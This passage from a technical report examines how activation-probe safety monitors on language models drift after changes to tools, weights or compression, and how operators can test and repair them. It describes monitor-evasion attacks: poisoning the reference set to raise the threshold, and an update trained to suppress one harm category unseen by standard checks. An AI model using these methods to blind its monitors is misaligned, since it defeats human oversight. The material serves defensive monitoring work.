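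Anyone who can add prompts to the reference set can weaken the monitor. With a 1% target and 1,000 reference prompts, an attacker needs only ten harmful prompts that outscore all the benign ones. Their scores become the ten highest, so the threshold rises to the lowest of them. When Shire and Kim inserted the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts and re-set the threshold, the monitor caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. They also tested a version that preserves the old threshold's rank among live traffic, which caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts with 1% of the traffic poisoned, but at most 1.8% with 2% poisoned.

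### Mapping new scores to old ones

A new threshold is not enough if other parts of the system use the score itself, as in Anthropic's monitor, which combines the probe's score with a second classifier's. Quantile mapping converts each new score to the old score with the same rank in the reference set:

s̃ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

F_old and F_new give the share of reference prompts that score at or below a given value under the old and new tools. The operator needs scores from both tools for the same reference prompts. Suppose the two distributions include the following three points.

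| Reference prompts with a higher score | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A new score of 1.6 is halfway between 1.0 and 2.2, so it maps to 2.5, halfway between 2.0 and 3.0. The old threshold of 2.0 still applies to the mapped scores.

*Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) uses this method to add new rules to a fraud detector without changing the detector's cut-off. For each cut-off on the old score scale, in steps of 0.1 points, the system finds the new score that would raise the same number of alerts on a stored set of transactions. It then assigns each new transaction the highest old-scale cut-off whose matching new score the transaction reaches. The method preserves only the number of alerts, because the new rules are meant to change which transactions trigger them.

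Berlin instead maps every release's scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 means 0.1%. In a test on credit-card fraud, Berlin fitted the map on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others, where the actual rates were 1.02% and 0.10%. The test used only one detector, so it shows that the map works on new data but not that scores stay comparable between releases.

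The mapping is least reliable for the highest scores. With 1,000 reference prompts, only one determines the 0.1% row of the table, and attacks may well score higher than any benign prompt. Berlin extends the mapping past the highest reference score with a straight line through its last two points, which is a guess because the reference set has no scores in that range.

A map fitted on benign prompts can also be wrong for harmful ones. If an update lowers benign scores by 1.2 and harmful scores by 2.0, the map adds 1.2 to every score and leaves the harmful ones 0.8 too low.

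A simpler version matches only the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores. It corrects an offset or a uniform stretch, but not a change in the shape of the distribution. This may often be enough. Shire and Kim used only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores to predict false-positive rates after an update. Their predictions of how much the rate changed were within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, but in many of those cases the rate had barely moved. In the 22 cases where it moved more than that, 17 predictions were within the same factor.

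*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* reports its measure in standard deviations instead of raw units. For Dolphin-2.9, which the paper's test classifies as having lost its safety training, the reading was 1.32 both at 16 bits and after compression to 4 bits. But compression rarely disturbs linear probes much, so this was an easy check of the measure's stability.

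### Subtracting a matched control

A matched control is a second prompt that resembles the first in everything except the property of interest. For the router prompt, it could be "How do I get into my own router?" The operator runs both prompts under the same tools and subtracts one score from the other. With the probe's weights w for raw activations, the difference is

s − s_c = w·(h − h_c)

where h_c and s_c are the control's activation and score. The bias disappears, as does any offset that the two prompts share.

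Suppose the control's activation is (3.0, −2.0, 11.0), which gives it a score of about 1.2. The router prompt scores 2.9, about 1.7 higher. If a new tool records the second coordinate 0.75 too high for both prompts, each score falls by 1.2 but the difference stays the same. If the tool doubles every score, the difference doubles too, so the operator needs a new threshold for it.

Unlike a percentile, the difference between a prompt's reading and its control's is reliable even if the offset varies from prompt to prompt, as long as each prompt has the same offset as its control. For example, a tool that handles long prompts differently could change how prompts rank against each other without changing the difference between two prompts of equal length.

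*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested the principle on a system that identifies rare diseases, comparing a candidate's raw score with its margin over competing candidates. Shifting all of an input's scores by an amount specific to that input lowered the raw score's AUROC from 0.822 to 0.790 but left the margin's at 0.796. With increasingly varied shifts, the raw score's AUROC fell to 0.531 and the margin's did not change.

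Before any shift, however, the raw score was the better predictor. The subtraction removed the part of the score that the candidates had in common, which contained useful information. Subtracting a matched control also removes useful information if the control shares some of the property that the monitor is meant to detect. Independent random errors don't cancel in the subtraction. If the two scores have such errors of equal size, the error in their difference is √2 times as large.

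Live traffic doesn't come with controls, so a person or a model would have to write one for every prompt, and the monitored model would have to process both the prompt and its control. The method therefore suits a fixed test set better. Subtracting the average score of a few stored controls avoids this work, but corrects only offsets that are the same for every prompt.

### Ranks within one activation

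A developer can also replace each coordinate with its rank within the activation, then train the probe on the ranks. The router prompt's activation, (4.0, −2.5, 12.0), becomes (2, 1, 3), because the second coordinate is the lowest and the third is the highest. Ranking needs no reference set during operation. The next table shows the ranks under some of the extraction errors described earlier.

| What the tool records | Activation | Original probe's score | Ranks |
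|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (4.0, −2.5, 12.0) | 2.9 | (2, 1, 3) |
| Centred residual stream | (−0.5, −7.0, 7.5) | 6.2 | (2, 1, 3) |
| RMSNorm output, all weights 1 | (0.54, −0.34, 1.61) | −4.5 | (2, 1, 3) |
| RMSNorm output, third weight 0.2 | (0.54, −0.34, 0.32) | −4.6 | (3, 1, 2) |

Centring and RMSNorm without learned weights don't change the ranks of coordinates within a vector, because each applies the same increasing map to every coordinate. The learned weights in a real model can change the ranks because they differ between coordinates. An offset in a single coordinate or a rotation of the whole activation can also change them. Within-vector ranks therefore don't help move a probe between separately trained models, whose coordinates don't correspond.

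Low precision creates many ties. Suppose an activation's 4,096 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About 1,200 of them have a size between 0.5 and 1, where bfloat16 has only 128 values for each sign, so about five coordinates share each value. Unless the software gives tied coordinates their average rank, it will order them arbitrarily. Ties are even more common among the features of a sparse autoencoder, because most are exactly zero for any given token.

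A ranking can be stable overall even when its top few entries change. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) reports that after 4-bit compression, the overall ranking of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) by one attention measure remained stable, but the set of highest-ranked heads changed.

### A precedent from gene expression

Biologists had a similar problem when they tried to diagnose diseases from gene activity. Laboratories use different platforms, which measure the same gene's activity on different scales and with different precision, so a cut-off from one platform may be useless on another.

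The top scoring pair method, or TSP, avoids cut-offs by asking which of two genes is more active in a sample. *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research*, a review, traces it to work by Geman and colleagues in 2004. They tested it on predicting whether breast cancer had reached the lymph nodes, classifying leukaemia, and distinguishing prostate cancer patients from healthy people. The method has three steps:

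1. Rank the genes within each sample by their activity.
2. For every pair of genes i and j, calculate how much the probability of gene i ranking below gene j differs between the two classes: Δᵢⱼ = |P(Rᵢ < Rⱼ | C₁) − P(Rᵢ < Rⱼ | C₂)|.
3. Choose the pair with the largest Δ, and classify each new sample by the order of those two genes.

Suppose gene A ranks below gene B in 90% of tumour samples and 15% of healthy ones. Then Δ is 0.75, and the rule "tumour if A is below B" correctly classifies 90% of tumours and 85% of healthy samples. A later version, k-TSP, takes a vote among several pairs.

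The evidence suggests these rules lose little accuracy. *Classification across gene expression microarray studies* describes k-TSP as performing as well as the leading algorithms while using relatively few genes. *Two-transcript gene expression classifiers in the diagnosis and prognosis of human diseases* concludes that two-gene rules perform consistently on new experimental data.

The orderings are also stable. *Differential expression analysis for individual cancer samples* reports that different platforms consistently found tens of millions of gene pairs with a stable order in a given normal tissue, especially pairs with a large difference in activity. But a classifier needs pairs whose order differs between sick and healthy people, and pairs with a large difference in activity may keep the same order in both. So this result is weaker evidence that the classifiers work across platforms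 than the number of pairs suggests.

Ranks also discard magnitude. A pair rule treats a gene that is slightly more active than another the same as one that is a hundred times more active. In *AUCTSP*, Kagaris, Khamesipour and Yiannoutsos (2018) argue that TSP ignores information that could improve its accuracy. They also found that TSP can select "pivot" genes, whose own activity doesn't differ between the classes.

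A related method keeps each gene separate and ranks its values across samples. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) does this within each platform and converts the ranks to a normal distribution:

x_norm = Φ⁻¹(rank / (n + 1))

where n is the number of samples. For a probe, the operator would rank each coordinate against its values in a reference set. A coordinate that ranked 842nd out of 1,000 would become 1.0. This cancels a separate increasing map for each coordinate, including the learned weights of RMSNorm, but it brings back the need to re-record a representative reference set after every change.

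### What remains untested for probes

No published study appears to have compared a probe on within-vector ranks with an ordinary probe before and after a change of tools. The closest evidence on relative readings comes from Shire and Kim, who tested re-set thresholds after a change in model weights rather than in extraction tool, batch size or chip.

The results for gene pairs may not carry over to activations. A gene has the same identity on every platform, and biologists can often find a few genes whose activity changes strongly with a disease. A model may instead represent a property weakly across thousands of coordinates, so that no single pair is very informative. In addition, 4,096 coordinates form about 8.4 million pairs, and with only a few hundred labelled prompts, some pairs would separate the classes well by chance.

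A developer could adapt a test from *Robust transcriptional tumor signatures applicable to both formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded and fresh-frozen samples*. The test ranks the genes in a fresh-frozen sample, identifies the pairs closest in rank, and counts how many keep their order in a chemically preserved sample from the same patient. For a probe, the developer would replace the two samples with activations from the old and new tools on the same prompt. Pairs close in rank are the most likely to swap, so counting only those pairs is a stricter test than counting all pairs.

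## Where order-based readings fail

Percentiles, quantile maps and ranks work only if a change of tools keeps the inputs in the same order, and only if that order reflects the property being measured. Either condition can fail, sometimes without any change of tools.

### Groups that move by different amounts

Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 2.0 covers two topics, cyber attacks and chemical weapons. An update lowers every cyber score by 2.0 and leaves the chemical weapons scores unchanged.

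| Prompt | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Positive | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Cyber 2 | Positive | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Cyber 3 | Negative | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Cyber 4 | Negative | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Chemistry 1 | Positive | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Chemistry 2 | Positive | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Chemistry 3 | Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chemistry 4 | Negative | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the update, every positive outscores every negative. Afterwards the harmless prompt Chemistry 3 outscores both cyber attacks, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 14/16, or 0.875. Any threshold that catches all four positives now flags Chemistry 3 too. No increasing map of the scores can restore the original separation, because it would have to send 1.4 to a higher value than 1.5.

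Strictly increasing maps preserve AUROC, so if a frozen probe's AUROC changes on the same labelled prompts, some of those prompts must have changed order. The drops Duan measured after fine-tuning therefore prove that prompts were reordered. The privacy monitor's median loss of 0.089 means at least 8.9% of positive-negative pairs lost their correct order. This reasoning fails if the storage format merges high scores into ties, or if the labels describe the model's own replies and so change with the model.

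To recognise a group shift, the operator can compute AUROC separately for each topic. In the example, it is still 1 within each topic. A separate threshold for each topic, 0.0 for cyber prompts, would correct the shift, but the operator must know every prompt's topic and have benign prompts for each topic. If 1,000 benign prompts cover ten topics equally, each threshold is set from only 100 prompts, and the estimate of a 1% false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

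Overall AUROC can change little even when the scores of a small group shift a lot. If one category makes up a tenth of the positives and its AUROC against the negatives falls from 0.99 to 0.50, overall AUROC falls by 0.049, just short of Duan's cut-off for a large drop. Shire and Kim tested an attacker who controls the update and trains it to lower the scores of one harm category while keeping the model close to an ordinary update. The attack reduced detection of one of the three targeted categories in three of five runs. It triggered neither a check based on AUROC nor one that estimates the false-positive rate from benign scores. A check using labelled harmful prompts from all three categories caught all of these cases, but Shire and Kim devised it after seeing the results.

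### Properties that form a circle

A single score can also fail because the property has no natural order from low to high. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for groups of sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year each form a circle in calendar order. They call such a feature irreducible because no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, but no single direction captures it.

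In the next table, the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The third column lists the output of a probe that reads only the horizontal axis.

| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
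| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Wednesday and Saturday get the same score, even though they are as far apart as two days of the week can be. Turning the axis by 10° breaks the ties, but Wednesday and Saturday are still neighbours in the new order: Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

A linear probe can still separate some sets of days on the circle. A cut-off of 0.8 on the horizontal axis picks out Monday, and a straight line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the other days. But no straight line in this plane separates Monday and Thursday from the rest. If probes detect a property's individual values well, but a single score rises and then falls again as the property steps through those values, this is a sign that the property is circular.

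The alternative is to compute the angle from both coordinates. This gives up the ranking, since a circle has no highest point, and requires a reliable centre. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) show how easily the centre moves in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They collected short web excerpts ending in a weekday and read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at that word. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the context moves Wednesday 0.65 to the right in the table, its angle falls from 103° to 66°, which is closer to Tuesday's than to Wednesday's original angle.

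Most of this scatter arose because the context shifted the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final word with each of the other days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which cut the scatter to 0.23 radii. This is again the matched-control method, and it requires seven runs of the model instead of one.

Angles that fall between two days on the circle don't seem to mean anything. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the circle represents time continuously, but Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°, when neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When they pushed the activation halfway towards the next day, the hour that the model predicted changed by about a minute. When a prompt favoured neither of two days, the activation mostly changed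 in its distance from the centre, which shrank by 21% to 27%. An operator should therefore read off the nearest day and not interpolate.

### Properties coded by size

Two pieces of information can share a direction and differ only in scale. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) studies recurrent networks trained to repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time into a single state vector. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 numbers in the state, stored each position's token at its own scale. In these networks, replacing tokens by editing a separate linear subspace for each position never produced the intended sequence, while editing at the right scale worked 83% to 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 numbers in the state, the subspace method always worked.

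A state with one number shows the problem. Token A is +1 and token B is −1, and whichever token comes second is stored at a tenth of the size of the first.

| Sequence | State | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | −1.1 | B | B |
| BA | −0.9 | B | A |
| AB | 0.9 | A | B |
| AA | 1.1 | A | A |

The sign of the state gives the first token. The second token alternates along the line, so no threshold classifies more than three of the four states correctly. This failure is recognizable because a linear probe identifies the second token perfectly when the first is always A, but not when the first varies.

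The reading that works subtracts the first token's contribution, +1 or −1, and takes the sign of the remainder. However, it is not robust to rescaling. If a new tool multiplies every state by 1.2, the order of the states doesn't change, but AB goes from 0.9 to 1.08. Subtracting 1 then leaves +0.08 instead of −0.1, so the method reads the second token as A instead of B.

Such codes may be less pure in networks trained on real language. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) found that position depended on both a shrinking scale and a systematic rotation in a recurrent network trained on natural words. Both studies concern recurrent networks, so they are weak evidence about the transformers that most monitors read.

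### Properties that depend on two things at once

A monitor might look for cases where the model helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Let a be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let b be +1 for a refusal and −1 for compliance. The model has made a mistake exactly when ab = −1. A linear score w₁a + w₂b averages zero over the two kinds of mistake and also over the two kinds of correct response, so it can't separate mistakes from correct responses. A probe has to multiply a by b, which makes it quadratic (degree 2).

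Lee and Kondor built an artificial property of this kind in 64 coordinates. Linear probes classified it with 50.1% accuracy and quadratic probes with 100%. On real mistakes of the kind described above, a linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a probe that multiplied the two scores reached 0.976. The linear combination may have done so well because the four combinations of risk and refusal weren't equally common. The sign of such a property is that linear probes detect both components well but their combination noticeably worse.

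A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, so it can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. Lee and Kondor's alternative multiplies just two weighted sums. They tested it on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using 60 scores from simpler probes on three Pythia models.

| Probe | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.73 to 0.76 |
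| Full quadratic | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Product of two weighted sums | 0.90 to 0.96 |

A product of two scores is not robust to offsets in either score. Suppose the mistake score is −r·f, where r is the risk score and f is the refusal score. A harmful request that the model answers has r = 2 and f = −0.5, and a harmless one that it refuses has r = −2 and f = 0.5, so both get a mistake score of 1.0. If a new tool adds 0.8 to every refusal score, the two mistake scores become −0.6 and 2.6. The offset preserves the order of the refusal scores but not the order of the products, so the operator has to correct each score before multiplying.

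### Directions without a sign

Some methods find a direction without labels and can't tell which end means yes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the best known, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

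L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Neither term depends on which answer is true. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01, and it stays 0.01 if the values are swapped. Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and bias turns every p into 1 − p, so if the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1, the reversed probe has the same loss. Two training runs can therefore produce opposite probes, one with an AUROC of 0.85 and the other with an AUROC of 0.15.

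Measures of internal consistency can't detect the reversal. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to matched pairs of safe and harmful statements. Its Polar Consistency measure compares agreement with one statement to disagreement with its opposite, and its Contradiction Index estimates how often the model agrees with both or rejects both.

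| | Safe, "Yes" | Safe, "No" | Harmful, "Yes" | Harmful, "No" | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Reversed probe | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a preference for safe statements and its reverse as a preference for harmful ones. Flipping the sign of the probe would reverse the pattern without any change in the model.

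Operators can fix this by setting the sign with a few statements that everyone accepts as true, such as "Cats are mammals". If the probe sorts 85% of such statements correctly, a majority vote over 11 of them picks the wrong sign only 0.3% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it picks the wrong sign 25% of the time. With this fix, the method is no longer label-free. After an update, the operator can instead score the same texts with the old and new probes and reverse the new probe's sign if the scores are negatively correlated.

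Setting the sign doesn't help if the probe has found the wrong property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, "Yes" versus "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not reflect the knowledge the developer wants. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests this problem, while one far below 0.5 suggests a reversed sign.

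### Ranks that depend on the coordinate system

Readings based on ranks within one activation depend on each coordinate keeping its identity. The architecture doesn't guarantee this in the residual stream, because layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices. A developer can rotate all the activations, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. A rotation by 45° turns the coordinates (3, 1) into (1.41, 2.83), which reverses their ranks. Some compression methods rotate the residual stream deliberately, to spread the values of a few very large coordinates across the others before rounding.

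Those large coordinates also take the top ranks for almost every prompt, so a list of the highest-ranked coordinates hardly depends on the text. And they magnify the effect of small rotations on smaller coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is 100, another is 1, and the ordinary coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. Rotating the pair by 1° adds 100 × sin 1°, or about 1.7, to the smaller one, which moves it from the 84th to the 99.7th percentile of ordinary coordinates.

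If the individual coordinates of the activations have changed but the dot product between any two prompts' activations is the same as before, the activations have rotated. A top-ranked list that barely differs between unrelated prompts indicates very large coordinates. Standardising each coordinate before ranking fixes the problem of large coordinates but not rotation.

Neurons have a more stable identity because a nonlinear function within the layer acts on each one separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 45° first makes both values positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (3, −1) again. The result depends on the coordinates in which ReLU is applied, so training ties the model's behaviour to those coordinates. The features of a frozen sparse autoencoder also have fixed identities, provided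 it still receives activations in the coordinates it was trained on. However, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and autoencoder features lose precision when the model is compressed.

Angles to anchors don't depend on the coordinate system, but a few large coordinates can still dominate them. They also aren't always more stable than standard probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, angles across several layers lost at most 0.4 points of AUROC on average, on a 100-point scale, after compression. After extra refusal training, angles within a single layer held up better than standard probes in the 3-billion-parameter model but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model.

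### Near-ties

Noise easily swaps two inputs with almost equal scores, which is also why lists of nearest neighbours change with the batch size. If two scores are g apart and each gains independent noise with standard deviation σ, they swap with probability

P(swap) = Φ(−g / (σ√2))

Suppose the scores of 10,000 prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and reviewers receive the 100 prompts with the highest scores. Around the hundredth place, neighbouring scores are about 0.004 apart. Noise of 0.01 swaps these neighbours about 40% of the time, but only about one of the 100 prompts drops off the list. The two highest scores are typically about 0.2 apart, so they almost never swap.

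If near-ties are the only problem, the prompts that swap places have scores within a few noise widths of each other, and running the old tools twice under varying load gives a similar number of swaps. The operator can then treat scores within that margin as tied. In the example, sending reviewers everything down to 0.02 below the cut-off adds about five prompts, but the length of the list then varies from day to day.

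### The top of an empty batch

Every batch has a highest score, even if nothing in it has the property. The nearest-day reading has the same flaw, because any word, including "Paris", has an angle on the weekday circle and so has a nearest day.

The highest score in a batch also grows with the size of the batch. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 100 averages 2.5 and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.9. If attacks average 3.0 with the same spread, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98, but the top score in a harmless batch of 10,000 is usually higher than a typical attack's score. To tell whether a top score is unusually high, the operator has to compare it with the top scores of harmless batches of the same size.

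A threshold set using stored benign prompts allows a monitor to flag no prompts in a batch. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless batches of 100 prompts, the monitor can flag only about 0.01% of harmless prompts, and setting a threshold for that rate takes at least 9,999 reference prompts. The next table compares this method with always flagging the top-scoring prompt.

| Rule | False alarms in harmless batches | Batches with one attack where the rule flags it |
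|---|---|---|
| Flag the top prompt | 100% | 68% |
| Flag scores above the threshold | 1% | 24% |

Using the threshold loses nearly two-thirds of the detections. Even so, flagging the top prompt makes sense only if reviewers have time to look at one prompt from every batch.

### How common these cases are in safety monitoring

Circles, scale codes and products may hardly matter in practice if most safety probes read properties that do lie along a line. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test. It compares linear and more complex probes trained to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a large dataset with many adversarial examples. The table gives test-set F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. A bilinear probe is a restricted kind of quadratic probe.

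| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 |

The largest gain over a linear probe is 1.5 points. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on held-out training data, so unfamiliar prompts lowered their scores far more than being linear did. The objection is largely right for detecting harmful prompts in general.

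The case for linear probes is less convincing for particular kinds of harm. On some models, the polynomial probes classified certain categories of harmful prompt up to 10% more accurately than linear ones, a difference that the overall score hides. Oldfield and colleagues also used labels that describe only the prompt. A monitor that compares two things, such as a request with the reply or a user's instructions with an agent's actions, is more likely to need product terms, as the 0.07 gap in Lee and Kondor's test of wrongful compliance and refusal suggests.

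The objection also doesn't apply to reordering, near-ties or empty batches, which affect even properties that lie perfectly along a line.

A developer can test whether a linear monitor is adequate without replacing it. Oldfield and colleagues keep the trained linear probe as the first part of their polynomial and fit the higher-degree terms on top. If those terms don't improve results on held-out prompts in any category, a linear probe is probably adequate for the property being monitored.

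## Testing and repairing a monitor after a change

An operator can tell most of these failures apart by running the same prompts before and after a change. The comparison should start with activations, then move to scores, verdicts, and finally error rates on labelled examples. Each step narrows down the cause, which determines the repair that is likely to work with the least effort.

### The replay set

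A replay set is a fixed collection of prompts, stored with the token IDs, activations, scores and verdicts from the old configuration. The operator has to record these before the change, because the old engine or weights may not be available afterwards. For a probe that reads one token at one layer, 10,000 activations of 4,096 numbers take about 164 megabytes in float32. For a probe that reads every token, a single million-token prompt takes about 16 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues recommend keeping activations on disk for probes that read a single layer, partly because new probes can then be tested on CPUs without running the model again.

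The test set should contain a random sample of benign traffic, every kind of attack the monitor covers, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and some long prompts and conversations. If the monitor reads replies, the set should also include replies the old model wrote, and the new model should process them as fixed text.

The operator also needs separate groups of prompts for fitting repairs, setting thresholds and testing, because a repair looks better than it is on the prompts used to fit it.

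Duan recommends re-testing monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after compression. Safety training deserves particular attention because Shire and Kim found that it moved monitors' operating points more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did. Providers update models under unchanged names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it also makes sense to run the replay set on a schedule to catch unannounced changes.

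### Finding the cause

Before the change, the operator runs the old configuration twice under varying load to measure ordinary variation. If the change includes a new extraction tool, the operator then runs the acceptance test for tools.

The operator first computes the relative distance between old and new activations, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. Khatri's results suggest that this is typically about 0.01 for unchanged weights in bfloat16. A much larger value is a sign that the new tool reads activations at the wrong point in the model, although a new version of the GPU software can also cause distances of a few hundredths. After fine-tuning, the distance is large even if the tool is correct, so the operator can check the read point by using the new tool on the old weights.

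Next, the operator plots each prompt's new score against its old one. If the points lie close to a rising line or curve, the prompts have kept their order, and probably only the stored threshold needs to change. If the points are widely scattered, the order has changed. The operator should plot each topic and prompt length separately, because two groups can form tight lines at different heights.

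Comparing the monitor's verdicts before and after the change shows how many decisions were affected, but the operator needs labelled prompts to tell whether those decisions got worse. The operator computes AUROC on these prompts, along with error rates at the stored threshold and at a new one. If AUROC has fallen, the operator trains a new probe on the new activations to find out whether they still contain the signal.

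| Cause | Activations | Scores | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong read point | Far from the old ones, even with the old weights | Usually scattered, but sometimes only shifted | Correcting the tool restores the old results |
| Shifted threshold | Close or far | Near a rising line or curve | AUROC holds, but error rates at the stored threshold change |
| Moved direction | Far from the old ones, with a correct tool | Scattered | The frozen probe's AUROC falls, but a new probe does as well as before |
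| Lost signal | Far from the old ones, with a correct tool | Scattered | A new probe also does worse, at every layer tried |

A new probe may do badly because it was trained on too few labels. A fair test compares it with a second new probe trained on the stored old activations of the same prompts. If both do badly, the training set is too small to show whether the model has lost the signal.

### What zero flips can prove

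If no verdict flips in n independent prompts, the true flip rate p may still be above zero. The probability of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. By this rule, zero flips in 1,000 prompts rule out a flip rate above about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no flips.

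Repeated readings of one prompt don't count as independent trials. Khatri found no flips in 201,960 float32 comparisons, which would put the upper limit on the flip rate at 3/201,960, or 0.0015%, if the comparisons were independent. But they reused 1,870 texts, so 3/1,870, or 0.16%, is a safer limit for new texts.

An operator can make the test more sensitive by adding prompts that score near the threshold, where flips are most likely. The operator should count these prompts separately, because their flip rate will be much higher than that of ordinary traffic.

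### Flips that favour one direction

Rounding should flip about as many verdicts from yes to no as from no to yes. A shifted threshold flips most of them the same way. McNemar's test detects this imbalance. With n₁₀ prompts flagged only before the change and n₀₁ flagged only after it, the statistic is

χ² = (n₁₀ − n₀₁)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

At the twentieth generated token, Khatri counted 6,671 flips in one direction and 6,813 in the other, which gives a statistic of 1.5. If both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so a value of 1.5 shows no sign of a consistent shift.

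The formula is unreliable for small counts. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare classifiers, switches to the binomial distribution when there are fewer than 20 disagreements. If N is the total number of flips, m is the smaller of the two counts, and X is the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin, the "mid-p" version of the test gives

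p = 2 × P(X ≤ m) − P(X = m)

With 12 flips one way and 3 the other, the mid-p McNemar test gives p = 0.021. The exact test, which doesn't subtract the probability of the observed split, gives p = 0.035. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, described exact tests as overly conservative and found that the mid-p version performed well.

McNemar's test needs no labels when the operator applies it to verdicts. Applied only to known attacks, it tests whether recall has changed. It can't detect a change that flips equal numbers each way, so the operator also needs the flip rate. A large replay set can also make a trivial shift statistically significant. For this reason, it helps to report the size of the change with a margin of error. If d = n₁₀ − n₀₁, the fall in the share of flagged prompts is d/n, with an approximate 95% margin of

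1.96 × √(n₁₀ + n₀₁ − d²/n) / n

### Benign examples for a low threshold

An operator who promises a maximum false-positive rate α can use a procedure that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, take from earlier work by Tong and colleagues. The operator sorts n benign scores and considers using the m-th highest as the threshold. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if fewer than m of the n prompts came from the top-scoring fraction α of all benign traffic. The probability of this is

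v(m) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to m − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator uses the largest m for which v(m) is at most the accepted risk δ, for example 5%.

The strictest choice is m = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score. Then v is (1 − α)ⁿ, which gives the minimum sample size in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016):

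n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

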